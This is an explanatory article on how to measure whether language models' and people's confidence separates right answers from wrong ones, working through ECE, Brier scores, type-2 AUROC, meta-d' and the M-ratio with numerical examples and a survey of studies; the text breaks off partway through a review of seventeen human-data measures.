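# Measuring Whether Language Models' Confidence Separates Right Answers from Wrong Ones: Type-2 AUROC, Meta-d' and Comparisons with People

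## Two properties of confidence: discrimination and bias

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Psychologists often study it by asking people to answer many questions and rate how sure they are of each answer, then comparing the ratings with the results. In the past few years, researchers have used the same procedure with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The practical reason is that models make mistakes in fluent prose and someone who asks one about medicine or law cannot check everything, so it would help if the model's confidence were lower when its answer was wrong.

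The type-1 task is answering the question, such as naming a capital city or deciding whether a film review is favourable. The type-2 judgment is the rating of confidence in that answer. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, credit the label "type 2" to Clarke and colleagues, who worked on signal detection in the 1950s. A confident correct answer is a type-2 hit, and a confident error is a type-2 false alarm. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour has made a type-1 error, but if she marked that reading as doubtful, her type-2 judgment was good.

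Confidence judgments over many answers have two properties that can vary separately. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes one's own correct answers from one's errors. Metacognitive bias is the overall tendency to report high or low confidence, regardless of accuracy. A boastful student and a timid one differ in bias but can have the same sensitivity, if each is surer of the right answers than of the wrong ones to the same degree. Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "discrimination" or "failure prediction". Fleming and Lau add metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what performance on the type-1 task makes possible.

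Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers, and measuring it requires confidence ratings on a probability scale. A rating of 70 percent implies that 70 percent of such answers should be correct, but a rating of 4 out of 5 has no defined accuracy to compare with, so there is no way to tell whether it is too high. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

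ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A score of zero is perfect. The result depends on the bin boundaries, which researchers rarely justify, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and sorts its answers into three levels of confidence.

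| Confidence | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 6 | 87% |
| Medium | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| Low | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| All | 70 | 30 | 70% |

The confidence levels help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. About one in eight answers in the top row is wrong, compared with more than half in the bottom row. A user with time to check only 25 answers would do best to check the 25 low-confidence ones, which include half of all the errors.

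Suppose the model assigns 95, 70 and 40 percent to the high, medium and low confidence levels. Mean confidence is then (46 × 95 + 29 × 70 + 25 × 40) / 100 = 74 percent, against an accuracy of 70 percent. With one bin per level, the high answers contribute 0.037 to the ECE, the medium ones 0.003 and the low ones nothing, for a total of 0.04. The model is well calibrated but slightly overconfident.

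Suppose instead that the model labels the same three levels 99, 98 and 97 percent. Mean confidence rises to about 98 percent and the ECE to 0.28. Someone who took these numbers at face value would expect two errors, but there are thirty. The ranking of the answers hasn't changed, so the type-2 AUROC is still 0.74. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme example of a participant who has perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration, because they report 100 percent confidence in every correct response and 99 percent in every wrong one.

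A model can also be perfectly calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If it reports 90 percent confidence every time and is right 90 percent of the time, its calibration is perfect, but users can't use its confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on calibrating models before and after they reason, warns that a model can score well on ECE by predicting its average accuracy for every question. Some real models also report nearly constant confidence, but they are not well calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time when asked for a plain percentage.

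One might hope that a single score could cover both properties. The Brier score is the usual candidate. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, so lower is better. Fleming and Lau give its standard decomposition into three terms:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration term − resolution term

The outcome variance depends only on accuracy, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy at each level. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each level departs from the overall 70 percent, and it is the forecaster's counterpart of sensitivity. The hundred answers give these values, with a third row for a model that says 70 percent throughout:

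| Labels | Mean confidence | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 70, 40 | 74% | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.036 | 0.177 |
| 99, 98, 97 | 98% | 0.282 | 0.112 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| 70 for every answer | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |

Relabelling does not change resolution, but it increases the calibration term almost fortyfold. The constant 70 percent then gets a better Brier score than the inflated labels, although only the inflated labels show a user which answers to check. So a good Brier score alone does not show which of the two properties a model has.

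Bias is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Someone with a few hundred graded answers can learn that this model is right 87 percent of the time when it reports 99 and 40 percent of the time when it reports 97, and can adjust its confidences to match. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences, so this adjustment doesn't reduce discrimination. No rescaling can improve the discrimination of a model that always reports 90, because every answer would still get the same confidence.

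Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense put calibration first. They want every benchmark to include a calibration score, and they found none in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. That is a fair objection, since a doctor who will accept a 2 percent risk of error but not a 30 percent risk needs accurate probabilities, not just a ranking. But their opening example is an argument for discrimination. They describe two models that are each right 90 percent of the time and prefer the one that flags its errors. By their definition, the model that always reports 90 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though it flags none of its errors.

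A single model can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well and still be overconfident. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, show this for GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, on multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC was 0.778, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

### Signal detection theory for a two-choice task

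Psychologists had already faced the same problem of separating ability from habit in the type-1 task. A person who says "yes, I heard it" on every trial never misses a tone, however poor their hearing. Signal detection theory measures ability and habit separately, and the more advanced measures of confidence build on it.

A task might have two classes of item, S1 and S2, such as negative and positive film reviews. In the theory, each item produces internal evidence, a single number x. Because of noise, x varies among items of the same class. In the standard version, the evidence for each class follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the S2 distribution has a higher mean. The observer sets a criterion c and responds "S2" whenever x is greater than c.

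Two proportions summarise the responses. The hit rate H is the share of S2 items that the observer labels S2, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of S1 items that the observer wrongly labels S2. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve (the inverse of its cumulative distribution), so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

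d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × (z(H) + z(F))

The first quantity, d' ("d-prime"), is type-1 sensitivity, the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations. The second, c, is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between them. An observer with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 has a d' of 2 and a c of 0. If the same observer becomes more willing to answer "S2" and moves the criterion half a standard deviation to the left, hits rise to 0.93 and false alarms to 0.31. Accuracy on a balanced set of items falls from 84 to 81 percent, but d' is still 2 because the observer's ability has not changed. The change in response habit appears in c, which is now −0.5.

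Further criteria on the same scale, on either side of c, determine confidence. An observer reports high confidence when the evidence is far from c in either direction, and low confidence when it is close to c. Fleming and Lau describe a bias towards high confidence as moving these outer criteria closer to c, so that more of both distributions falls in the high-confidence regions.

This picture also shows why a notion of efficiency is needed. Suppose an observer with c = 0 reports high confidence whenever the evidence lies more than one standard deviation from the criterion. If d' is 2, the observer is highly confident in 59 percent of the correct answers and 14 percent of the errors. If the task becomes harder and d' falls to 1, the same rule gives 45 and 22 percent. Confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones less well, although the observer uses the evidence in the same way.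 When d' is zero, correct answers are due to chance, and introspection cannot distinguish them from errors.

Comparing the raw sensitivity of a strong model and a weak one therefore partly measures which is better at the task. This is Servajean and Servajean's main criticism of earlier work on language models. Psychologists can correct for task performance by calculating meta-d', the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, and dividing it by the actual d'.

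The formulas use only counts of responses, so they can be applied without finding an evidence axis inside a language model. But they assume that the responses behave as if such an axis existed, with roughly normal noise of equal spread. This assumption may be false for a given model and task.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

A person's confidence comes from asking. With a language model there are two usual sources, and the choice between them matters a good deal.

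Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Confidence can also be calculated from the probabilities the model uses to generate text. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, though researchers usually work with the logarithm, the token log-probability. Long answers get low products because more probabilities are multiplied, so many studies use the geometric mean instead. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 have a product of 0.54 and a geometric mean of 0.73. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the option's letter is enough.

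Several groups had already measured how well calibrated token probabilities were before *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. It tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the probabilities of lettered options were well calibrated, increasingly so in larger models. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then judge it true or false, and they measured the probability it gave to "true". Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, at first looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature, a single parameter that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, largely fixed this.

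Many commercial systems gave no access to token probabilities, so researchers turned to the confidence that models state in words. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models, including GPT-4, how confident they were in their answers. The models mostly gave figures between 80 and 100 percent, well above their accuracy. Better prompts could reduce the ECE considerably, but telling right answers from wrong ones stayed difficult. Methods with access to the model's internals did only a little better, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522, where 0.5 is chance. Xiong, Hu and colleagues also noted that token probabilities can be high for a false claim, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where each word follows naturally from the last.

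Later studies compared stated confidence with token-probability confidence in newer models and found that the two agree only weakly. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across single items. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence on the same items. This difference in level concerns bias, and rescaling could remove it. The weak correlation matters more for sensitivity, because it means that the two sources often rank the answers differently.

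Steyvers and Peters concluded from the literature up to 2025 that token probabilities consistently discriminate better than stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the comparison can depend on the text that precedes the answer when its token probability is read. Using five open models and four question sets, they changed only this text and held each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed. Token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. Changing the text reversed which measure discriminated better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only reversals that the statistical intervals support. "Token confidence" evidently covers several different measurements, so a study that omits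 which text preceded the answer leaves out important information.

Stated confidence and token log-probabilities may not track the same thing. In four models that do not reason at length before answering, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token log-probabilities, after calibration, tracked correctness more closely. If that pattern holds in other models, a stated 95 percent is better read as a sign that the model will stand by its answer than as an estimate of its chance of being right. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) suspect that the choice of source explains some of the disagreement between published results, and they found little systematic work on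 it.

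## How type-2 AUROC and meta-d' are calculated

Type-2 AUROC and meta-d' both start from two proportions:

type-2 hit rate = confident correct answers / all correct answers

type-2 false-alarm rate = confident wrong answers / all wrong answers

Researchers need a rule for what counts as "confident". A two-level scale has only one possible cutoff, but a scale with more levels has several. Researchers therefore apply each cutoff in turn and plot the results as a curve, the type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC). In 1959, Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner distinguished this curve from the ordinary ROC, which describes the type-1 task.

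The hundred answers from the previous section, 70 correct and 30 wrong, have three levels of confidence. Two dividing lines can therefore separate confident answers from less confident ones, and a trivial third line counts every answer as confident.

| Levels counted as confident | Type-2 hit rate | Type-2 false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40/70 = 0.571 | 6/30 = 0.200 |
| High and medium | 60/70 = 0.857 | 15/30 = 0.500 |
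| All | 1 | 1 |

The curve plots hits on the vertical axis against false alarms on the horizontal axis, running from (0, 0) through these points to (1, 1). If confidence were unrelated to correctness, errors would get high confidence as often as correct answers did, so the points would lie on the diagonal and the area under the curve would be 0.5. Perfect discrimination gives an area of 1. Here, straight lines join the points, and the three strips under them have areas of 0.0571, 0.2143 and 0.4643, which add up to a type-2 AUROC of 0.736.

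AUROC can also be calculated from its definition as a probability. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) was written for radiologists who rate scans from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". It showed that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal scan gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. This result holds whatever the shape of the two distributions of ratings, and it also applies directly to correct and wrong answers.

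The 70 correct and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs:

| Which answer in the pair has more confidence | Number of pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 40 × 24 + 20 × 15 = 1,260 | 1,260 |
| Neither | 40 × 6 + 20 × 9 + 10 × 15 = 570 | 285 |
| The wrong one | 20 × 6 + 10 × 15 = 270 | 0 |

The total is 1,545 out of 2,100, or 0.736 again. The calculation uses only the order of the confidence levels, so relabelling them in the previous section left the AUROC unchanged.

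Merging levels, however, can lower the AUROC. If the model gave its medium and low answers the same number, 390 pairs of answers that had different confidence ratings would become ties, and the AUROC would fall to 0.686. A coarse scale usually lowers the AUROC in this way, even when the underlying judgment is good. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on five levels. Joining the ROC points with straight lines gave an area of 0.893, while fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings gave 0.911.

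Hanley and McNeil also give a formula for the standard error, which is about 0.056 for the hundred answers. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.85. A hundred questions are enough to show that this model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but not to rank it against another model with an AUROC of 0.70.

### Why an easier task gives a higher AUROC

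In the previous section's example, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on a harder task, even though the observer used the evidence in the same way. Signal detection theory lets us calculate exactly how the task's difficulty affects AUROC.

Take an ideal observer, one whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer, and suppose that this observer has no preference for either response. On each trial, the evidence in favour of the right answer follows a normal distribution with mean d'/2 and standard deviation 1. The answer is correct if this evidence is positive. The observer is confident if the evidence lies more than a distance t from the decision criterion, in either direction. A confident correct answer therefore requires evidence above t, and a confident error requires evidence below −t. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies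 below x. Then

type-2 hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − t) / Φ(d'/2)

type-2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − t) / Φ(−d'/2)

The denominators are the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer. Varying t while holding d' fixed traces out the whole curve.

The area under that curve has a neat formula. Draw two of the observer's answers at random and add together the evidence for the right answer in each. The sum has mean d' and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(d'/√2). It is always positive if both answers are correct and never if both are wrong. If one is correct and the other wrong, the sum is positive exactly when the observer is more confident in the correct one. With p for accuracy, this means

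Φ(d'/√2) = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC

and solving for AUROC gives the last column below.

| d' | Accuracy | Type-2 hit rate at t = 1 | Type-2 false-alarm rate at t = 1 | AUROC on a continuous scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.446 | 0.217 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.594 | 0.143 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.741 | 0.093 | 0.90 |

All three observers are ideal. An AUROC of 0.66 could come from perfect use of the evidence on a hard task or poor use of it on an easy one, and the AUROC alone isn't enough to tell which. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to check, because the AUROC describes how useful the confidence is in either case.

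Type-2 AUROC also depends on the type-1 criterion. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, found that the area under the best possible type-2 curve is largest when the observer gives the same response on almost every trial. Suppose a film-review classifier has a d' of 1 and calls nearly every review negative. It is then right about nearly all the negative reviews and wrong about nearly all the positive ones. Its confidence is lower for reviews that look positive, so confidence now helps separate the two classes, which the answers were meant to do. This also separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC approaches 0.76, compared with 0.66 for an unbiased classifier with the same d', although accuracy on a balanced set falls from 69 to about 50 percent.

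AUROC also depends on whether the observer uses the confidence scale in the same way for both responses. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, compare two observers with a d' of 2 and no response bias. One reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1 unit from the criterion. The other requires 1.5 units for an "S1" response but only 0.76 for an "S2" response. Both have an overall type-2 false-alarm rate of 0.14, but the first has a type-2 hit rate of 0.59 and the second 0.54. Fleming and Lau call AUROC free of bias, which holds for a general tendency towards high or low confidence but not for a tendency to be more confident in one kind of answer than in the other.

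### Type-2 d' is no substitute

Since d' separates ability from bias in the type-1 task, the obvious move is to apply the same formula to the type-2 rates:

type-2 d' = z(type-2 hit rate) − z(type-2 false-alarm rate)

Kunimoto and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2001. It needs only one dividing line between high and low confidence and takes a few seconds to compute. Unfortunately it does not do what d' does. Here are the values for an unbiased ideal observer with a d' of 2 who becomes more and more reluctant to report high confidence:

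| Confidence criterion t | Type-2 hit rate | Type-2 false-alarm rate | Type-2 d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.822 | 0.421 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.143 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.009 | 1.50 |

The index rises by a third even though the observer has the same evidence throughout and makes full use of it. Barrett and colleagues found that, for an observer without response bias, type-2 d' is highest when the observer is almost never confident. Comparing models by type-2 d' would therefore tend to favour one that rarely reports high confidence over one that often does, even if their confidence carried the same information.

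The measure d' assumes two normal distributions of equal variance. That may be reasonable for the evidence from two classes of stimulus, but it can't also be true of the evidence behind correct answers and errors, because the decision criterion cuts off both of those distributions. For an unbiased observer, the errors come from the thin tail on the wrong side of the criterion, so most of them lie close to it. Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore worked out the distributions in 2003 and showed that they are neither normal nor equal in variance.

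With more lopsided criteria, type-2 d' can exceed d' itself or be negative, as if the observer's confidence were worse than useless. Barrett and colleagues describe an observer with a d' of 1 who is confident in every "absent" response and in hardly any "present" responses, and whose type-2 d' can be negative. These cases are extreme, but even with all hit and false-alarm rates between 0.05 and 0.95, Barrett and colleagues found two sets of criteria that gave the same ideal observer type-2 d' values of 0.40 and 0.95.

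### Finding meta-d'

Galvin and colleagues' finding that type-1 sensitivity and the type-1 criterion determine an ideal observer's type-2 curve also suggested a better method. It should be possible to work backwards from an observed type-2 curve to the type-1 sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce it. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) turned this idea into a measure called meta-d' in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*.

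Suppose a model labels 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and reports either high or low confidence in each answer. It has a d' of 2 and no preference for either label, so it gets 8,414 right and 1,586 wrong. It reports high confidence in 3,754 of the correct answers and 344 of the wrong ones, in the same proportions for both labels. The type-2 hit rate is then 3,754/8,414, or 0.446, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is 344/1,586, or 0.217.

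To find meta-d', we try different values of d' for an ideal observer. For each one, we choose the confidence criterion that reproduces the hit rate of 0.446 and calculate the resulting false-alarm rate.

| Trial value of d' | Confidence criterion needed | Resulting type-2 false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

An ideal observer with the model's actual d' of 2 would have been confident in only about 100 of the 1,586 errors, not 344. The ratings match those of an ideal observer with a d' of 1, so meta-d' is 1. Dividing by the actual d' gives the M-ratio:

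M-ratio = meta-d' / d' = 1 / 2 = 0.5

Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30 percent of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. By that interpretation, this model loses half of the evidence. The search also fits the confidence criterion, so in theory a general tendency towards high or low confidence should change the criterion but not meta-d'. However, later tests on human data found that the M-ratio is not completely independent of d' and bias.

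Meta-d' measures absolute type-2 sensitivity, while the M-ratio measures that sensitivity relative to d'. A second model might also have a meta-d' of 1 but a d' of only 1. In Maniscalco and Lau's terms, the two models have the same absolute sensitivity, since their ratings separate right from wrong equally well by this measure. The second has higher relative sensitivity because it reaches the same meta-d' with less evidence. A developer looking for wasted information would care about the M-ratio, while a user deciding how far to rely on the ratings would care more about absolute sensitivity.

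Real observers usually prefer one response to some degree, so the method must set a type-1 criterion for the ideal observer. Maniscalco and Lau considered three ways of holding this criterion constant while d' varies. Suppose the actual d' is 3 and the criterion c is 1, two thirds of the way from the midpoint to the centre of the S2 distribution. If a trial value of d' is 1, the S2 distribution is centred at 0.5. Keeping c at 1 would put the criterion well beyond that centre, and keeping the likelihood ratio at the criterion constant would move it to 3. They chose to keep the relative criterion, c' = c/d', constant, which moves c to 0.33, again two thirds of the way to the centre.

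The formulas then apply to each response separately. For "S2" responses, with a trial value d and a confidence criterion k above c, they become

type-2 hit rate = Φ(d/2 − k) / Φ(d/2 − c)

type-2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−d/2 − k) / Φ(−d/2 − c)

The formulas for "S1" responses are mirror images of these, with separate confidence criteria. Because the two responses are treated separately, meta-d' ignores the lopsided use of the scale that lowered the overall AUROC in the earlier example. Maniscalco and Lau consider it an open question whether such lopsidedness reflects bias or sensitivity. It does make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones for someone who sorts a model's answers without looking at the labels, and AUROC includes that loss.

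### Fitting the model to ratings

With more than two levels of confidence, usually no single value of d' reproduces all the ratings exactly. A five-level scale has four confidence criteria on each side of the decision criterion, so the fit has nine free parameters, including meta-d'. These have to fit sixteen independent proportions, which come from the counts of each rating for each combination of stimulus and response. Even with two levels there is usually a mismatch, because the best-fitting value may differ between "S1" and "S2" responses. The film-review example had an exact fit only because it was symmetrical.

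Maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the parameters that make the observed ratings most probable. The model gives each rating a probability P, which is the area between two neighbouring confidence criteria divided by the total area for that response. The program then maximises

log L = Σ n(rating, stimulus, response) × log P(rating | stimulus, response)

where n is the observed count. It holds the relative type-1 criterion at its observed value and keeps the confidence criteria in the right order. An older routine minimises the squared differences between observed and predicted rates instead. Barrett and colleagues added a version that solves for the two responses separately and averages the results, weighted by how often each response occurs. It gave similar values to the least-squares routine in most of their tests.

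Maniscalco and Lau checked the likelihood method on 10 million simulated trials. Their simulated observer had a d' of 2, and its confidence ratings were affected by the same noise as its decisions plus an equal amount of additional noise. The fitted meta-d' was 1.07. They warn that such a result is descriptive and doesn't identify the cause. Fleming and Lau point out that an observer whose confidence criteria vary from trial to trial would also get a low M-ratio, even without any loss of evidence.

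In small samples, some cells of the table are empty, often the one for confident errors, and the fit becomes unstable because z changes very quickly near 0 and 1. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every count, but this can distort the estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where any of the relevant rates is below 0.05 or above 0.95. For language models, this rule would exclude the strongest models on easy tasks, because a model without response bias that is right more than 95 percent of the time has a hit rate above the limit.

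Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, offers a different remedy for studies with many participants and few trials each. The usual procedure estimates an M-ratio for each participant and then compares the averages, as if every estimate were equally reliable. Fleming's hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the whole group at once. It assumes that participants' log M-ratios come from a common normal distribution, and estimates the mean and spread of that distribution together with the individual values. A participant with few trials contributes less to the group mean, and their own estimate moves towards it. The model produces a range of plausible values rather than a single number, and doesn't need a constant added to empty cells.

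The logarithm is used because the M-ratio is a ratio, and on a log scale 0.5 and 2 are equally far from 1. It also compresses the extreme values that appear when d' is small, although some researchers prefer to avoid division and report the difference, meta-d' − d'.

Fleming compared the methods on simulated groups of 20 people with known M-ratios. With fewer than about 200 trials per person, the single-person methods produced too many false positives, in which the M-ratio appeared to differ from its true value. They tended to underestimate it when d' was low and overestimate it when d' was high. The hierarchical method kept false positives under control down to about 50 trials. Its starting assumption centres the group on an M-ratio of 1, but it also recovered true values of 0.5 and 1.5 in most conditions, so its estimates didn't come mainly from that assumption.

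Researchers studying language models can often solve the problem by asking more questions. Servajean and Servajean gave each model 10,000 sentences per task, and 20,000 in a task where d' was above 3 and errors were therefore rare. They used a Bayesian fit from Fleming's toolbox. A hierarchical fit could also pool several models, but it assumes that they come from a common distribution, which is harder to defend for a handful of systems from different companies than for volunteers from one population.

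### Different sensitivity for the two responses

A single meta-d' can hide a difference between the two responses. A person looking for a faint light may be good at telling whether their "yes" answers are correct but poor at telling whether their "no" answers are. Maniscalco and Lau therefore describe a response-specific meta-d', which fits the "S1" and "S2" responses separately. In one simulation with a d' of 2, they added a lot of noise to confidence after "S1" responses and none after "S2" responses. The estimated meta-d' was 0.78 for "S1" responses and 2.00 for "S2" responses.

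A difference in the type-1 evidence can also produce this pattern. The standard model assumes that evidence varies equally for both classes of stimulus. If it varies more for S2 than for S1, confidence will separate right from wrong "S2" responses better than "S1" responses, even when it uses all the evidence. Maniscalco and Lau simulated such an observer, with an S2 distribution about 1.4 times as wide as the S1 distribution, and analysed the data as if the widths were equal. Response-specific meta-d' came out at 1.05 for "S1" and 2.40 for "S2", although the simulation included no metacognitive difference. A real metacognitive difference can also be mistaken for unequal widths, since a model with unequal widths fitted the data from the noisy-confidence simulation fairly well.

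Meta-d' can be calculated with unequal variance, but the researcher has to supply the ratio of the two distributions' widths. Researchers often estimate this ratio from confidence ratings, which is circular because the same ratings then determine both the correction and the quantity being corrected. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, the web page that distributes the fitting code, Maniscalco recommends assuming equal variance unless the ratio comes from a type-1 curve that doesn't rely on confidence. Getting such a curve requires shifting the observer's type-1 criterion directly, for example by changing the rewards for each response.

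For a language model, a prompt could do this. Servajean and Servajean told models that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and the criterion usually moved in the expected direction. In a few cases d' changed too, so the prompt doesn't always affect the criterion alone. Another option is to show one item of each class together and ask which is which. The two possible orders should then produce equally variable evidence, even if the two classes do not.

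### How an M-ratio can exceed 1

The maximum M-ratio is 1 for an observer whose decision and confidence use the same evidence, but higher values are mathematically possible and can arise in several ways. *Overlapping yet dissociable contributions of superiority illusion features to Ponzo illusion strength*, a study of visual perception, calls values above 1 "superefficiency" and describes them as not well understood.

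Meta-d' can exceed d' when observers gather extra evidence after answering. Barrett and colleagues simulated observers who had to answer quickly but kept gathering evidence before rating their confidence. In their main example, meta-d' was above d' at every setting of the criteria they tried. A language model that commits to an answer and then reasons about it before rating its confidence could likewise have more evidence for its rating than it had for its answer. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* mentions a related possibility, that decisions and confidence depend on partly parallel streams of processing. Each stream might then carry information that the other lacks.

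Errors in the response itself can have the same effect. A person with a d' of 2 might press the wrong key on one trial in ten, notice every time and report low confidence. These slips would reduce accuracy from 84 to 77 percent and the measured d' to 1.5. If the person is otherwise an ideal observer with t = 1, the ratings correspond to a meta-d' of about 2.3, which makes the M-ratio about 1.5. The ratio is high because the slips lower d' and the low confidence given to them raises meta-d', not because the person's introspection is better than ideal in any interesting sense. Something similar could happen when a language model picks its answer at random from its own probabilities and then gives low confidence to an unlikely pick.

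A small sample can also push the estimate above 1 by chance, particularly when d' is close to zero. So can a wrong assumption about variance. In the simulation with unequal widths, assuming equal variance gave a d' of 1.7, so the response-specific ratio for "S2" was about 1.4.

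## Tests of the measures on human data

Meta-d' equals d' by definition for an ideal observer. People and language models are not ideal observers, so it matters more how the measure behaves when part of the theory is wrong. Barrett and colleagues simulated several such cases. In one, the evidence decayed and picked up noise between the answer and the confidence rating. Meta-d' came out below d', as it should, and hardly changed when the confidence criteria moved. Moving the type-1 criterion affected meta-d' slightly more, but far less than it affected type-2 d'. Random shifts in the type-1 criterion from trial to trial also did little harm. When the evidence for one class of stimulus was twice as variable as for the other, meta-d' depended more on the criteria, but in almost all cases it still fell below d' when the observer had lost evidence and rose above d' when the observer had gained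 some.

Extreme rates are more damaging. The previous section's rule of leaving out cases with rates below 0.05 or above 0.95 must also apply to the type-1 rates of the fitted ideal observer, which can be extreme even when the observed confidence rates are moderate. This happens when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very well, so the estimate becomes unstable for some of the observers whose confidence does this best.

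Barrett and colleagues also simulated 10,000 people with 50 trials each, a d' of 0.91 and a meta-d' of 0.44, 0.85 or 1.54. Leaving out only the people with rates of exactly 0 or 1 made the average estimate of meta-d' too high. Leaving out everyone with a rate below 0.05 or above 0.95 made it too low, by a larger amount, because this rule removes more outliers on one side than on the other. In another simulation, with 300 trials per person, the bias was roughly zero under both rules.

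All these observers follow some version of signal detection theory, but confidence might arise in another way. Rausch and colleagues (2023) simulated ratings from six models in *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence*. The M-ratio was independent of task performance and of the criteria in only one model, where the observer draws separate evidence for the confidence rating. In the other five, it depended on performance, the criteria or both, to a degree that ranged from negligible to very large.

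Researchers haven't settled which model describes people's confidence. Shekhar (2023) fitted several models to data from three large perceptual experiments. A model in which extra noise affects confidence but not the decision fitted best in two of them, and a different model fitted best in the third. A new model that combined two of the better ones then fitted better than all of them. The M-ratio's derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that it is independent of performance, and this has to be checked on data.

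### Seventeen measures and six datasets

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) is the most thorough check. It used six datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. In all six, people made two-choice perceptual judgments, such as whether a display contained more X's or more O's. The datasets ranged from 10 people with 4,900 trials each to 484 people with 210 trials each.

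Five of the 17 measures were not corrected for performance: type-2 AUROC, meta-d', two correlations between confidence and correctness, and the difference between mean confidence in correct answers and in errors. Ten more were versions of these five, corrected by either dividing by or subtracting the value expected from an ideal observer with the same d' and criterion. These ten included the M-ratio. The last two, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, are parameters of explicit models of how confidence becomes inaccurate.

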